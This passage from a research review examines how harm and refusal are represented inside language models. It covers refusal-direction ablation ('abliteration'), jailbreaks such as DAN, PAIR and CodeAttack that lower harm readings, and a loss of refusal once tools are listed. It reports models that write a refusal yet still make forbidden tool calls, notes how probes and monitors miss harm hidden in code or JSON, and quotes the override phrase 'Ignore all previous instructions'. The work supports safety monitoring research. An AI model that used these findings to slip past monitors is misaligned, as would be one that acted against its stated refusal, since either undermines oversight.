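A harsher test is to permanently remove the refusal direction from a model's weights. Hobbyists publish many of these "abliterated" models, using the method of Arditi and colleagues. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared small models from four families in three versions each: the base model before chat training, the chat model and the abliterated model. For each version, he fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Harm was about as easy to detect in the abliterated models as in the chat models, with AUROCs within 0.003 of each other.

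The base models also separated harmful from harmless prompts well, with AUROCs of at least 0.970 for the best method. So a model doesn't need chat training to acquire the signal, though chat training can rotate the direction used to detect it. In three families, the base and chat directions were 17° to 39° apart, and the base direction worked nearly as well on the chat model as the chat direction did. In Gemma-3, they were 73° apart. The base direction still had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat model, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for the chat direction.

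Others have found the same separation between harm and refusal in newer and larger models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, a model that reasons before it answers. Zhao and colleagues had found about 0.1 in Llama 2. The average harmful and harmless readings in GPT-OSS were about five standard deviations apart. But refusal depended on harm in only two of the study's four models. In a third, it seemed to respond to moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth were ambiguous between the two.

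*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found a weak harm signal in the middle layers of a multilingual model and a much larger refusal signal in the late layers. The refusal signal is almost at right angles to the harm direction at every layer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that, in conversations with several turns, directions from the instruction tokens separated harmful from harmless content better in most settings than directions from the tokens after them.

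In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), researchers pruned the weights that a model uses to write harmful responses. The model could still detect harmful requests and explain what made them harmful. Recognising harm and writing harmful responses therefore depend at least partly on different weights.

A model can also respond to a stronger harm signal without refusing. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes steering Llama 3.1 along a recognition direction while it answered ambiguous requests. Llama 3.1 rarely refused, and in 90.5% of cases it wrote the harmful version and added a warning. Qwen2.5-Coder behaved similarly when it renamed a variable to an insult and then advised against the name.

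### Jailbreaks that hide the harm as well

Some jailbreaks lower the harmfulness reading too. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both prompt signals under three attacks. They also took a reading during the reply by averaging the hidden states of its first 32 tokens. To get harmful replies from models that would otherwise refuse, they ablated the refusal direction. Their harmfulness direction for replies runs from benign replies to these harmful ones.

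For successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, the readings were:

| Attack | Harmfulness at the end of the request | Refusal at the decision position | Harmfulness during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | High | Low | High |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack, which disguises the request as code | Near zero | Near zero | Moderate |

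The DAN jailbreak fits Zhao and colleagues' account, in which the model recognises that a request is harmful but doesn't refuse it. Requests rewritten by PAIR don't fit, because they gave lower harmfulness readings than harmless prompts. A monitor that checked only the end of the request would miss them, although one that also checked the reply could still catch the harm there.

Of the three, CodeAttack is the most relevant to code. Its harmfulness reading on the prompt stayed near zero at every layer, so a chat-based monitor had little to detect. During the reply, the readings moved away from those of benign replies but did not reach the level of ordinary harmful ones. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

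Chua and colleagues then trained the models so that a high reading on either direction would come with a high reading on the other. In Llama-3.1-8B this cut PAIR's success rate from 47.0% to 6.0%, but CodeAttack's only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Their explanation is that the training can only strengthen a signal that is already present. The agreement between the readings and the behaviour makes it less likely that the near-zero readings were a measurement error, but it doesn't show whether the code, the disguise or the position of the reading caused them.

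The separation between the harm and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were close together around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. A monitor that reads a layer where they are close may pick up a mixture of the two.

### More than one harmfulness, more than one refusal

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies from one category of risk to another, while refusal directions are more consistent. So a direction fitted to requests about weapons might detect insults poorly even in ordinary chat. A weak reading for the insult in the running example could come from its category rather than from the code around it.

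Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, seem at first to contradict this. They trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, and asked how many dimensions the 55 directions needed. They stacked the directions into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much of the set lies along each of a series of perpendicular lines. With these values in order from largest to smallest, the effective rank is the smallest $K$ for which the first $K$ lines cover a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

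$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\ge\; \tau\,(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2)$$

With $\tau$ at 0.95, $K$ was 1 in all but one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The 55 kinds of harm shared almost a single direction.

The set-up may explain much of this. Each probe learned from only ten harmful prompts, and the harmless examples always came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. All 55 probes could therefore learn the same shortcut of recognising prompts that don't look like Alpaca. Their average accuracy fell from 0.90 on similar prompts to 0.65 on new datasets, and "the" and "Halifax" were among the words that scored highest for data theft. Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction and trained new probes on what remained. These were highly accurate too, so the first direction hadn't captured everything that distinguished the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

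Refusal also involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of prompts, covering hate speech, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and other reasons not to comply. Like Arditi and colleagues, they subtracted the model's activations on harmless prompts from its activations on prompts that call for a refusal, whether or not the model had refused. Most pairs of the resulting directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

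Ablation showed a bigger difference. When the team removed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals nearly disappeared, but the model still declined roughly 30–50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Pan et al. (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, likewise found secondary directions alongside a dominant one, including some linked to role-playing and hypothetical stories. Pan et al. could also bypass a model's safety training by removing certain trigger tokens from harmful requests. *Minionese* (2026) describes related work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found cones of directions that could each control refusal.

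*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a tighter comparison, with 213 sets of four prompts matched on topic and format within each set. One prompt asks for something the model can't know, such as a fact about an invented person, and another asks for something it shouldn't provide. The other two are near copies that it can answer. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Probes trained on safety refusals reached 80–86% accuracy on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals reached only 58–63% on safety refusals.

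This overlap would give a monitor false alarms. A high refusal reading could mean that a programmer asked for something dangerous, or only that a missing file made the request impossible to answer.

### A harmful string in the middle of a file

In the running example's plain request, the last instruction token comes right after the description of the insult. The JSON row ends with a quotation mark and a bracket, and the moderation test ends with `== 1`. In a real file, hundreds of harmless lines might follow the insult. If the user pastes the file and then asks how many rows it has, the last instruction token is part of a harmless question.

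Attention lets the final token draw on the insult, however far back it is, but the model doesn't have to carry that information forward. Harmfulness matters to the reply when the request is plain but hardly matters when the task is to count rows, so a model may have learned not to carry it forward in that case. The hidden states at the insult could then register harm while the reading at the final token stays low. No one appears to have measured this in code, but some results from chat make it plausible.

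*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* follows how refusal builds up across layers and tokens. When adversarial suffixes suppress the signal at the end of the prompt, a pattern in earlier positions often survives. Llorente-Saguer also compared reading prompts at the decision position with taking the largest value that each entry of the hidden state reached at any token of the same prompts. Both methods detected harm well, but their directions were about 73° apart on average. Removing the decision-position direction changed the AUROC of the second method by at most 0.02.

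So harm can be detected throughout the text, even without the direction that works at the end. A monitor could do this by scoring every token of a file, but it would need a direction fitted for that purpose and a way to combine thousands of scores without constant false alarms.

Differences in final punctuation can also distort results measured at the last token. Llorente-Saguer found that every harmful prompt in AdvBench, a standard test set, ended with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless Alpaca prompts ended with any punctuation. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation separated the two sets with an AUROC above 0.99. He therefore removed the punctuation before fitting his directions. Otherwise, a direction fitted at the last token could partly detect full stops instead of harm, which is a concern for source code because it very often ends in punctuation.

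*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that the remedy depends on whether the harmfulness signal disappears or goes unused. A model that has lost the signal may need more or better safety data, while one that has the signal but doesn't use it needs a stronger link between recognising harm and refusing. The researchers tried to distinguish the two cases by transferring a probe to the encoded prompts, but withdrew the attempt as unsound.

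In the chat experiments, the answer to the first of the four questions is clearly yes for short requests in prose, since a fitted direction can decode harm even in models that no longer refuse. The answer to the second is mostly yes, as Llorente-Saguer's directions, fitted to AdvBench, kept average AUROCs of about 0.96 on two other sets of harmful prompts. The answer to the third is partly yes, because Latent Guard's fixed rule caught many jailbreaks, but a request rewritten with PAIR can push the reading below that of harmless prompts. On the fourth, models often don't act on the signal.

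CodeAttack is the only one of these tests that presented the request as code. The direction fitted to chat prompts failed to detect the harm in the CodeAttack prompt. This leaves open whether the model represents the harm internally, because a direction fitted to such prompts might still find it. Chua and colleagues suggest including such prompts when fitting the directions, but leave a systematic study to future work.

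## Experiments that give the same request in chat and with tools

When a language model uses a tool, it writes structured data. The software around the model supplies a list of functions with their descriptions and arguments. The model names the function to run and fills in the arguments, usually as JSON. An assistant with an email tool might carry out the plain request from the running example with this call:

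```json
{"name": "send_email",
 "arguments": {"to": "colleague@example.com",
               "body": "You are useless and nobody wants you on this team."}}
```

With tools, the insult is a string in a data field, much as it was in the JSON row. Researchers can give a model the same request once as chat and once with tools, which makes it easier to attribute any difference to the form. Three studies from 2026 did this and also measured hidden states. They are the closest controlled evidence on harmful text in code and data.

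### Refusals fall once tools are listed

Rodríguez and colleagues took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a test set that comes with the functions needed to carry out each task. They gave the tasks to eight models in five settings:

- **Chat:** the model has no tools and answers in prose.
- **Agent prompt:** the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) describes an autonomous assistant with tools, but the input lists none.
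- **Tools listed, mild prompt:** the input lists seven general tools and the functions for the task, but the user's message asks for an answer in prose.
- **Tools listed, full prompt:** the same, except that the system prompt also tells the model to issue tool calls where it can.
- **Tool action:** the tools and the full prompt stay, and the user's message now tells the model to carry out the task with them.

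The models refused these shares of the harmful tasks:

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools listed, mild prompt | Tools listed, full prompt | Tool action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
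| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt had no consistent effect on its own. Listing the tools lowered refusals in every model, even though the user was still asking for plain English and nobody had told the model to act. The drop at this stage was 35–88% of the final drop with the full prompt and 23–62% with the mild prompt.

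Factors other than caution also affect these rates. A language model judged the chat replies, whereas a script checked whether the model had called the relevant function in the tool settings. In chat, the models also refused between 23% and 61% of AgentHarm's harmless tasks, not counting replies that only mentioned missing tools, so some chat refusals of harmful tasks may not have been mainly about harm. Llama-3.1-8B, the most extreme case, was less extreme when it could work over several turns, refusing 31.6% of the full set of harmful tasks compared with 7.5% in a single turn.

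Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in matched sets of three: a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and more pressure to comply. They then used fixed rules to check five models' tool calls for 20 forbidden actions. Many of these actions involve no alarming words. For example, a call can break a rule by setting `include_phi` (protected health information) to true or by leaving an approval field empty.

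Of the harmful requests that each model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to a forbidden call in the ordinary tool version. Command R's low rate is weak evidence of safety, because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Only the prompts with tools named the tools, so the wording changed along with the setting. Rodríguez and colleagues separated the effects of wording and setting better by keeping the task text the same across five settings.

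Models sometimes refuse in text but still make the tool call in the same turn. When a user asked Gemma-3-27B to "quietly" fetch a patient's record, it wrote that it couldn't, then called the function with the protected information included. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had already reported such cases in all six models they tested. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found that 33.6% of the calls seven open models made for harmful requests came with a written refusal. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that tools also lower refusal rates in models that process images.

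### How well the chat direction works with tools

Rodríguez and colleagues tested the chat harmfulness direction on new chat prompts and on tool prompts. Across models, its AUROC ranged from 0.811 to 0.947 on the chat prompts and from 0.758 to 0.913 on the tool prompts. The drop was small in most models and largest in Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUROC fell from 0.947 to 0.809.

Directions fitted to the tool prompts did about as well on those prompts as the chat direction, with AUROCs of 0.735 to 0.921, and did slightly worse in four of the eight models. Two rather different directions can rank requests similarly because harmful and harmless requests differ in many related ways. The chat and tool directions also overlapped substantially. Even their lowest cosine similarity, 0.22, is high for a space with thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to a right angle.

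Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, found a larger loss. They took 400 harmful requests from ToolSafety, a dataset of tool-use scenarios, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write a harmless version of each with as few changes as possible. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of the harmful requests in chat and 3% in an agent format with tools. A direction fitted to chat prompts separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of 0.927 in chat but only 0.740 in the agent format. Fitting a new direction to the agent format raised the latter to 0.834, so a new direction recovered some of the lost separation, but no single direction of this type recovered the rest.

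To find out which part of the agent format was responsible, the researchers added the parts one at a time and kept the chat direction fixed. They then changed the tool descriptions in two ways. The AUROCs were:

| Input | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Plus a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Plus instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
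| Plus tool descriptions in JSON | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| The same, but with the descriptions in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| The same, but with invented words in the JSON | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the agent format | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |

The tool descriptions caused the largest single fall in separation in all three models. Rewriting them as plain text restored most of the separation, whereas keeping the JSON and replacing the meaningful words with invented ones did not. The plain-text versions kept the functions' names, purposes and arguments but removed the brackets, type declarations and other JSON structure. Length had little effect. Pan and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to associate these JSON descriptions with taking action.

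To test this further, they averaged the change in Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states when plain-text descriptions became JSON. For harmful requests, this change pointed partly against the chat harmfulness direction at every layer. Subtracting this average change while the model ran raised refusals from 5% to 47.5%, with 7.5% of outputs malformed. At twice the strength, 77.5% of outputs were malformed. The result at the lower strength is evidence that the change caused by JSON affects behaviour.

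A separate behavioural test suggests that newer models may be less sensitive to the format. The researchers asked each model to judge whether a request was safe before using any tools, and blocked those it judged unsafe. When the tool descriptions were in plain text instead of JSON, refusals of harmful AgentHarm tasks rose from 6.2% to 72.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36.9% to 73.3% in Qwen3-8B. Refusals rose less in Gemini 3.1 Flash, from 70.5% to 79.5%, and fell in GPT-5.4-mini, from 66.4% to 57.4%.

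### Which neurons produce the reading

The same harmfulness reading could come from different computations in the two settings. Rodríguez and colleagues looked for such a difference in the MLP neurons of four late layers. When a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector to the hidden state. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $o_j$ its fixed vector and $r$ a harmfulness direction fitted to both settings together, the neuron's contribution to the reading is

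$$s_j = a_j\,(o_j \cdot r).$$

For each neuron, they subtracted its average contribution on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Doing this once for chat and once for tools gave two differences, $\Delta s_j^{\text{chat}}$ and $\Delta s_j^{\text{tool}}$. They then ranked the neurons by

$$q_j = |\Delta s_j^{\text{tool}}| - |\Delta s_j^{\text{chat}}|.$$

Neurons at the top of the ranking matter more with tools, and those at the bottom matter more in chat. When the researchers estimated the neurons' contributions twice in the same setting, using different requests, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.96 to 0.98 in every model except gpt-oss-20b. Between chat and tools, the correlation was only 0.11 to 0.45.

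To test whether the difference had any effect, the researchers ran new harmful requests with each selected neuron fixed at its average activation for harmless requests in that setting. In both chat and tool use, fixing the neurons selected for that setting lowered the final harmfulness reading more than fixing those selected for the other. This held in all seven dense models, which use all their weights for every token, when the researchers fixed 800 or more neurons. The selected neurons also had a larger effect than random neurons matched for layer and size of contribution. The pattern didn't hold in gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its parts.

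It also didn't hold consistently for attention heads, the parallel units inside each attention step. In 8 of 28 comparisons in the dense models, the heads selected for the other setting had the larger effect. In 6 of 28, random heads had a larger effect than the selected ones. The remaining heads may compensate when a few stop working, so these results don't prove that the two settings share attention heads, but they limit the evidence for separate computations to the MLP neurons.

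The researchers chose neurons that write directly to the harmfulness reading, then measured that reading. They didn't measure whether switching off the chat neurons changed how often the model refused. Still, the test helps explain why a direction found in chat might work less well with tools, since part of the reading with tools comes from neurons that contributed little in chat.

### Tools raise the threshold for refusal

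Rodríguez and colleagues also compared refusal rates in the two settings at similar harmfulness readings. With tools, the models mostly complied below a certain reading and mostly refused above it. In chat, refusal depended much less on the reading, and the models refused often even when it was low. The gap in refusal rates between the settings was 43 to 98 percentage points among the third of requests with the lowest readings, and smaller among the third with the highest.

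The team defined the refusal threshold as the reading at which a model refuses half the time. With tools, the threshold was within the range of readings for harmful requests in all eight models. In chat, it was below that entire range in five, so those models were likely to refuse even the mildest harmful requests. The threshold was higher with tools than in chat in every model.

In the dense models, 81–100% of requests also had a lower reading with tools than in chat, but this shift can't explain the higher threshold. If tools lower every reading, a tool prompt with the same reading as a chat prompt contains a request that would have scored higher in chat. The models still refused the tool prompts less often, so correcting for the shift would widen the gap.

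A more serious doubt is that the reading may mix recognition of harm with readiness to refuse. The researchers took it at the decision position, where Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states reflect the coming refusal more than the harm. In the tool study, the harmfulness and refusal directions at that position were also very similar, with cosine similarities of 76–97% of the highest value that noise in the estimates would allow. Such a mix would make it less surprising that refusals rise steeply with the reading. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the reading still separated harmful from harmless requests when the model complied with nine in ten of the harmful ones, so it must reflect either more than readiness to refuse or a readiness too weak to produce a refusal.

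The threshold could be higher with tools because the tool setup itself makes the model more inclined to call one. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes such a tendency, which the meaning of the request has to suppress. A harm signal strong enough to stop a chat reply might then be too weak to stop a tool call. The researchers who measured the thresholds did not establish where the difference came from, and it could have arisen at any stage of training.

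Gupta and colleagues fitted a harmful-minus-harmless direction to chat prompts and, like Arditi and colleagues, called it the "refusal direction". Lower readings along this direction predicted unsafe tool calls in all five models, with AUCs (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.76 to 0.86. The average reading on harmful requests was also lower with tools than in chat in every model except Llama-3.1-70B, which showed no significant drop.

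If the lower reading caused the unsafe calls, then restoring it should prevent them. The researchers did this by activation patching, in which they gave each tool prompt the reading $p$ of its chat version and left the rest of the hidden state alone:

$$x \mapsto x + (p - x \cdot r)\,r$$

In the toy example, with $r$ = (0.6, 0.8), a hidden state of (3, 1) has a reading of 2.6. Restoring it to the 6.4 of the plain request adds 3.8$r$ and moves the state to (5.28, 4.04). In the real models, patching had these effects:

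| Model | Unsafe calls prevented | Prevented because the model made a safe call instead |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 90% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 13% | 3% |

When patching prevented an unsafe call, the model usually called no tool at all. Of the calls that patched models still made, 80–96% were unsafe. The reading therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Gemma's high figure comes from a small number of unsafe calls. The direction also had unexpected effects in some models. Removing it from Qwen3-14B in chat raised refusals from 78% to 94%, although removing a direction that produces refusals should lower them.

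Nawal and colleagues built their refusal direction by comparing refused requests with answered ones when the model had no tool. In all seven of their models, it pointed partly against the direction associated with calling a tool. Steering along it changed how often the model called a tool in all four models that gave a usable comparison. Mistral-Nemo's call rate was 71.4 percentage points lower than when it was steered by the same amount in a random direction, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 11.9 points higher. Refusing in words and declining to call a tool are evidently related, but the relationship varies too much between models to use one as a measure of the other.

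### Is the signal preserved or weakened?

Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that harm remains highly decodable with tools, while the other two groups describe a weakened refusal signal. The different terms, "harm" and "refusal", are misleading because all three groups computed their main direction by subtracting activations for harmless requests from activations for harmful ones. They also measured it at practically the same position, the last token before the reply, so position can't explain the disagreement. None of them tested the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues had found harmfulness most clearly.

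The studies do differ in other ways:

| Study | Requests | Layer | Main evidence on the signal | Allowance for a general shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez and colleagues | AgentHarm tasks with the same wording in both settings | The deepest layer examined | AUROC, and refusals at similar readings | Compared the drop with random directions |
| Gupta and colleagues | Their own prompts, reworded for tools | 81–84% of the way through the model | Average reading | None for the drop |
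| Pan and colleagues | ToolSafety requests with harmless twins | Varied with the test | AUROC | Not needed for AUROC, which ignores uniform shifts |

Much of the disagreement arises because some studies report rankings and others report averages. A uniform drop in the readings would lower the average but not the AUROC, so one group could correctly report a weaker signal and another a preserved one. In the first study, readings fell for 81–100% of requests, much like the drop that Gupta and colleagues found.

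A drop along the harmfulness direction need not have anything to do with harm, however. Adding tools changes the prompt a great deal, and the hidden state moves along many directions at once. Rodríguez and colleagues therefore measured the shift along each direction $u$ relative to the normal spread of readings along it:

$$d(u) = \frac{|\Delta \cdot u|}{s(u)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference between the hidden states in chat and with tools, and $s(u)$ is the standard deviation of the readings along $u$ within each setting. They compared the harmfulness direction with 400 random ones. In every model, the shift along the harmfulness direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles. Gupta and colleagues made no such comparison and didn't subtract each setting's average, so the drop they found may be part of the same general shift. This doesn't undermine their finding that lower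 readings predict unsafe calls, because a shift common to all tool prompts wouldn't change how those prompts rank.

A uniform shift can't explain the fall in AUROC reported by Pan and colleagues, but that fall doesn't really conflict with the first study. Both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B, and the chat direction's AUROC fell with tools in both studies, from 0.947 to 0.809 in one and from 0.927 to 0.740 in the other. One group emphasised how much separation remained, while the other emphasised how much was lost. The studies also used different requests and tool descriptions, which could account for the gap between 0.809 and 0.740.

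The choice of layer probably also matters. In most of the models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested, the chat and tool directions grew further apart with depth, so measurements at the deepest layer show close to the largest difference. Gupta and colleagues also measured late in the model, but found cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.80 in three of their five models. Llama-3.1-70B, the only model in both studies, gave similar results, with 0.26 in the first and 0.21 in the second. The differences between the other figures may therefore come more from the models than from the methods.

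The experiments suggest that tools preserve most of the information about harm but move part of it off the chat direction. Tools also lower the readings and make the model less likely to refuse at a given reading. A monitor with a fixed threshold set on chat would probably miss some harmful requests made with tools, though none of the three groups measured this.

These studies may also involve more than one kind of harm. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) compared harmful content with unsafe tool use, such as making a payment when the user only asked for an invoice review. The directions for the two were nearly at right angles in most layers. A direction fitted to harmful chat requests might therefore miss a tool call that skips an approval, even if it works well on an abusive email.

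### Harm that a model writes and harm that it reads

In all three studies, the user still asks for something harmful in plain English, and the researchers took their main measurements before the model wrote any JSON. For the email at the start of this section, they would have measured the hidden state after the request to send the insult, with an email tool available, rather than at the insult inside the `body` field. The studies therefore concern harm that a model is about to write as data, whereas the model only reads the harmful content in the JSON row and the test fixture, and the user may be asking only for a row count or a bug fix.

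The experiment with JSON tool descriptions comes closest to filling this gap. It shows that JSON elsewhere in the prompt can weaken the harmfulness signal for an English request, but that JSON was a harmless list of functions. A harmful string inside the JSON might produce a strong signal of its own, or the surrounding structure might weaken that signal too.

Rodríguez and colleagues ran a smaller test in which the harm did depend on the text that would go into a field. In its 250 scenarios about sending messages, the model had to withhold private information about a third party. The same tool could send either a private detail or a harmless work update. Directions fitted to tool prompts separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.965 to 1.000. However, the user's request still described the content in English, and the harmless version said that the update contained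 nothing private or confidential, which alone could have made the two easy to tell apart.

The studies also leave the form of the call unchanged. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) varied it in *ToolRosetta* to test guards, which are models that read a proposed action as text and decide whether to block it. They rewrote the same JSON calls as Python, shell commands and prose, and used a program to check that the Python and shell versions preserved every argument. General-purpose models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed their verdicts. But for four of five specialised guards, the false-positive rate on one benchmark rose by 21 to 47 percentage points when the calls became shell commands. A probe fitted to one form could have the same weakness, but this experiment measured only the guards' verdicts.

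Some evidence suggests that models respond less to a danger they read about than to one the user states. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In one task, a user asks for a spa booking for a client. The agent can read on one page that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C, and on another that the hot tub is at 40 °C. Across all tasks, general-purpose models from outside the main US laboratories made the harmful choice in 17.5–91.6% of runs when the facts appeared only on the pages. The range fell to 1.1–22.0% when the user's instruction included one sentence stating the danger. The same sentence stopped the agents far less often when it appeared in an email on the screen.

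The agents could usually identify the danger when asked about the pages directly, so they hadn't simply failed to understand them. But the email reached them as an image and came from someone other than the user, so we can't conclude that its being data caused the result. Zhou and colleagues also measured only behaviour. The warning on the screen may have produced a weaker harm signal than the one in the instruction, or an equally strong signal that affected the agent's actions less.

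## Experiments with source code, other languages and multiple-choice answers

There is no direct test on string literals, data files, comments or test fixtures. The closest evidence comes from *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026), which applied probes to the same requests alone and inside data. Other researchers have changed the language of a request or the kind of answer it calls for. Those changes are less similar to the running example, but the experiments show that a signal can persist under one change of form and weaken under another.

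### The same requests alone and inside data

Wu and Wei wanted to use the size of the model and the number of labelled examples to predict how well a probe will work. They needed very large test sets that a probe couldn't solve by spotting a few telltale words, so they had Claude rewrite harmful requests from public collections as an ordinary person might type them, and write a harmless counterpart for each. One harmful request asks which home printer makes passable twenty pound notes, and its counterpart asks about stage money. There are more than 500,000 such pairs.

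They then placed pairs inside 65 templates from three collections of prompt-injection attacks, which hide instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The templates imitate retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, emails and other untrusted data. One is an email record with named fields and the request in its `body` field, much like the running example's JSON row. Another asks for the output of a short Python program that has the request in a comment. With the plain request from the running example, a prompt of that kind might contain:

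```python
import math
print(math.sqrt(16))
# Write a message telling a colleague that she is useless.
```

Both twins in a pair went into the same template, so only the wording of the request differed. The main probe reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores along the text and keeps the highest one. Wu and Wei also put pairs into jailbreak templates. The table gives the number of labelled examples that the probe needed to reach an AUROC of 0.90:

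| Model | Request alone | Inside data | Inside a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 920 | 8,200 | Not reached |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 460 | 5,300 | 96,000 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 350 | 2,400 | 29,000 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 120 | 1,300 | 20,000 |

"Not reached" means that a million examples weren't enough. The number of extra examples that the data templates require rises steeply with the target AUROC. To reach 0.95, the 72-billion-parameter model needed 790 examples with the request alone and 83,000 with the request inside data.

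With a million examples, the remaining error follows a simple law. If $E$ is 1 minus the AUROC and $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, then

$$E(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

For requests alone, $A$ is 0.054 and $\alpha$ is 0.412; for requests inside data, they are 0.093 and 0.189. From the smallest model to the largest, the formula gives an AUROC that rises from about 0.93 to 0.99 for requests alone and from about 0.89 to 0.96 inside data. Harm was therefore easier to decode in larger models in both forms, but the gap between the forms stayed at 0.03 to 0.04 across the whole range of sizes.

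The answer to the first of the four questions is yes for requests inside data, but only with many more examples. The second and third questions remain open because Wu and Wei trained a new probe for each test set and didn't try the probe for bare requests on the requests inside data.

Something other than the data format may have made the task harder. Many of the templates contain attack phrases such as "Ignore all previous instructions", which might distract a probe in any format. The jailbreak templates, which are mostly prose, made harm even harder to decode, so the problem may be surrounding text of any kind. However, about a fifth of the jailbreak examples also had the request in a cipher or similar encoding. The examples inside data also ended with a fixed refusal from the assistant, which the bare requests lacked.

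The results pool all 65 templates, so there is no separate figure for code comments. They also come from base models, not chat models. Wu and Wei found lower errors in the chat versions of Qwen2.5, but on a test of true and false statements. A probe fitted to hidden instructions, such as a request in an email field, might also ignore the insult in the JSON row because it isn't an instruction.

Testing a retrained probe also requires a strict control. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes a probe for the content of encoded prompts. A permutation test, which compares a probe's score with the scores it gets on shuffled labels, would have supported a claim that the probe worked on 14 encodings. The researchers instead compared the probe's score with a baseline for text that is impossible to decode, and claimed that it worked on only two. A test on source code could use a similar control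 by scrambling the string beyond recovery. If the probe still detected the insult, it would be responding to something other than the string's content.

### Whether code and prose share features

Researchers can also look for shared patterns without choosing a label in advance. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's hidden states from a limited number of parts. For a hidden state $x$, a common version computes

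$$f = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first step gives every feature an activation and sets all but the largest activations to zero. The second adds up the directions of the remaining features, and training brings the result $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), for example, the autoencoders have 4,096 features, of which about 64 are active at a time. Researchers then try to work out what a feature represents from the text on which it is active.

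In the running example, if a feature for insults were active on the plain sentence, researchers could check whether it was also active on the same words in the string literal and the JSON row. However, the autoencoders in that study were trained on chat dialogues, so their features might describe source code poorly.

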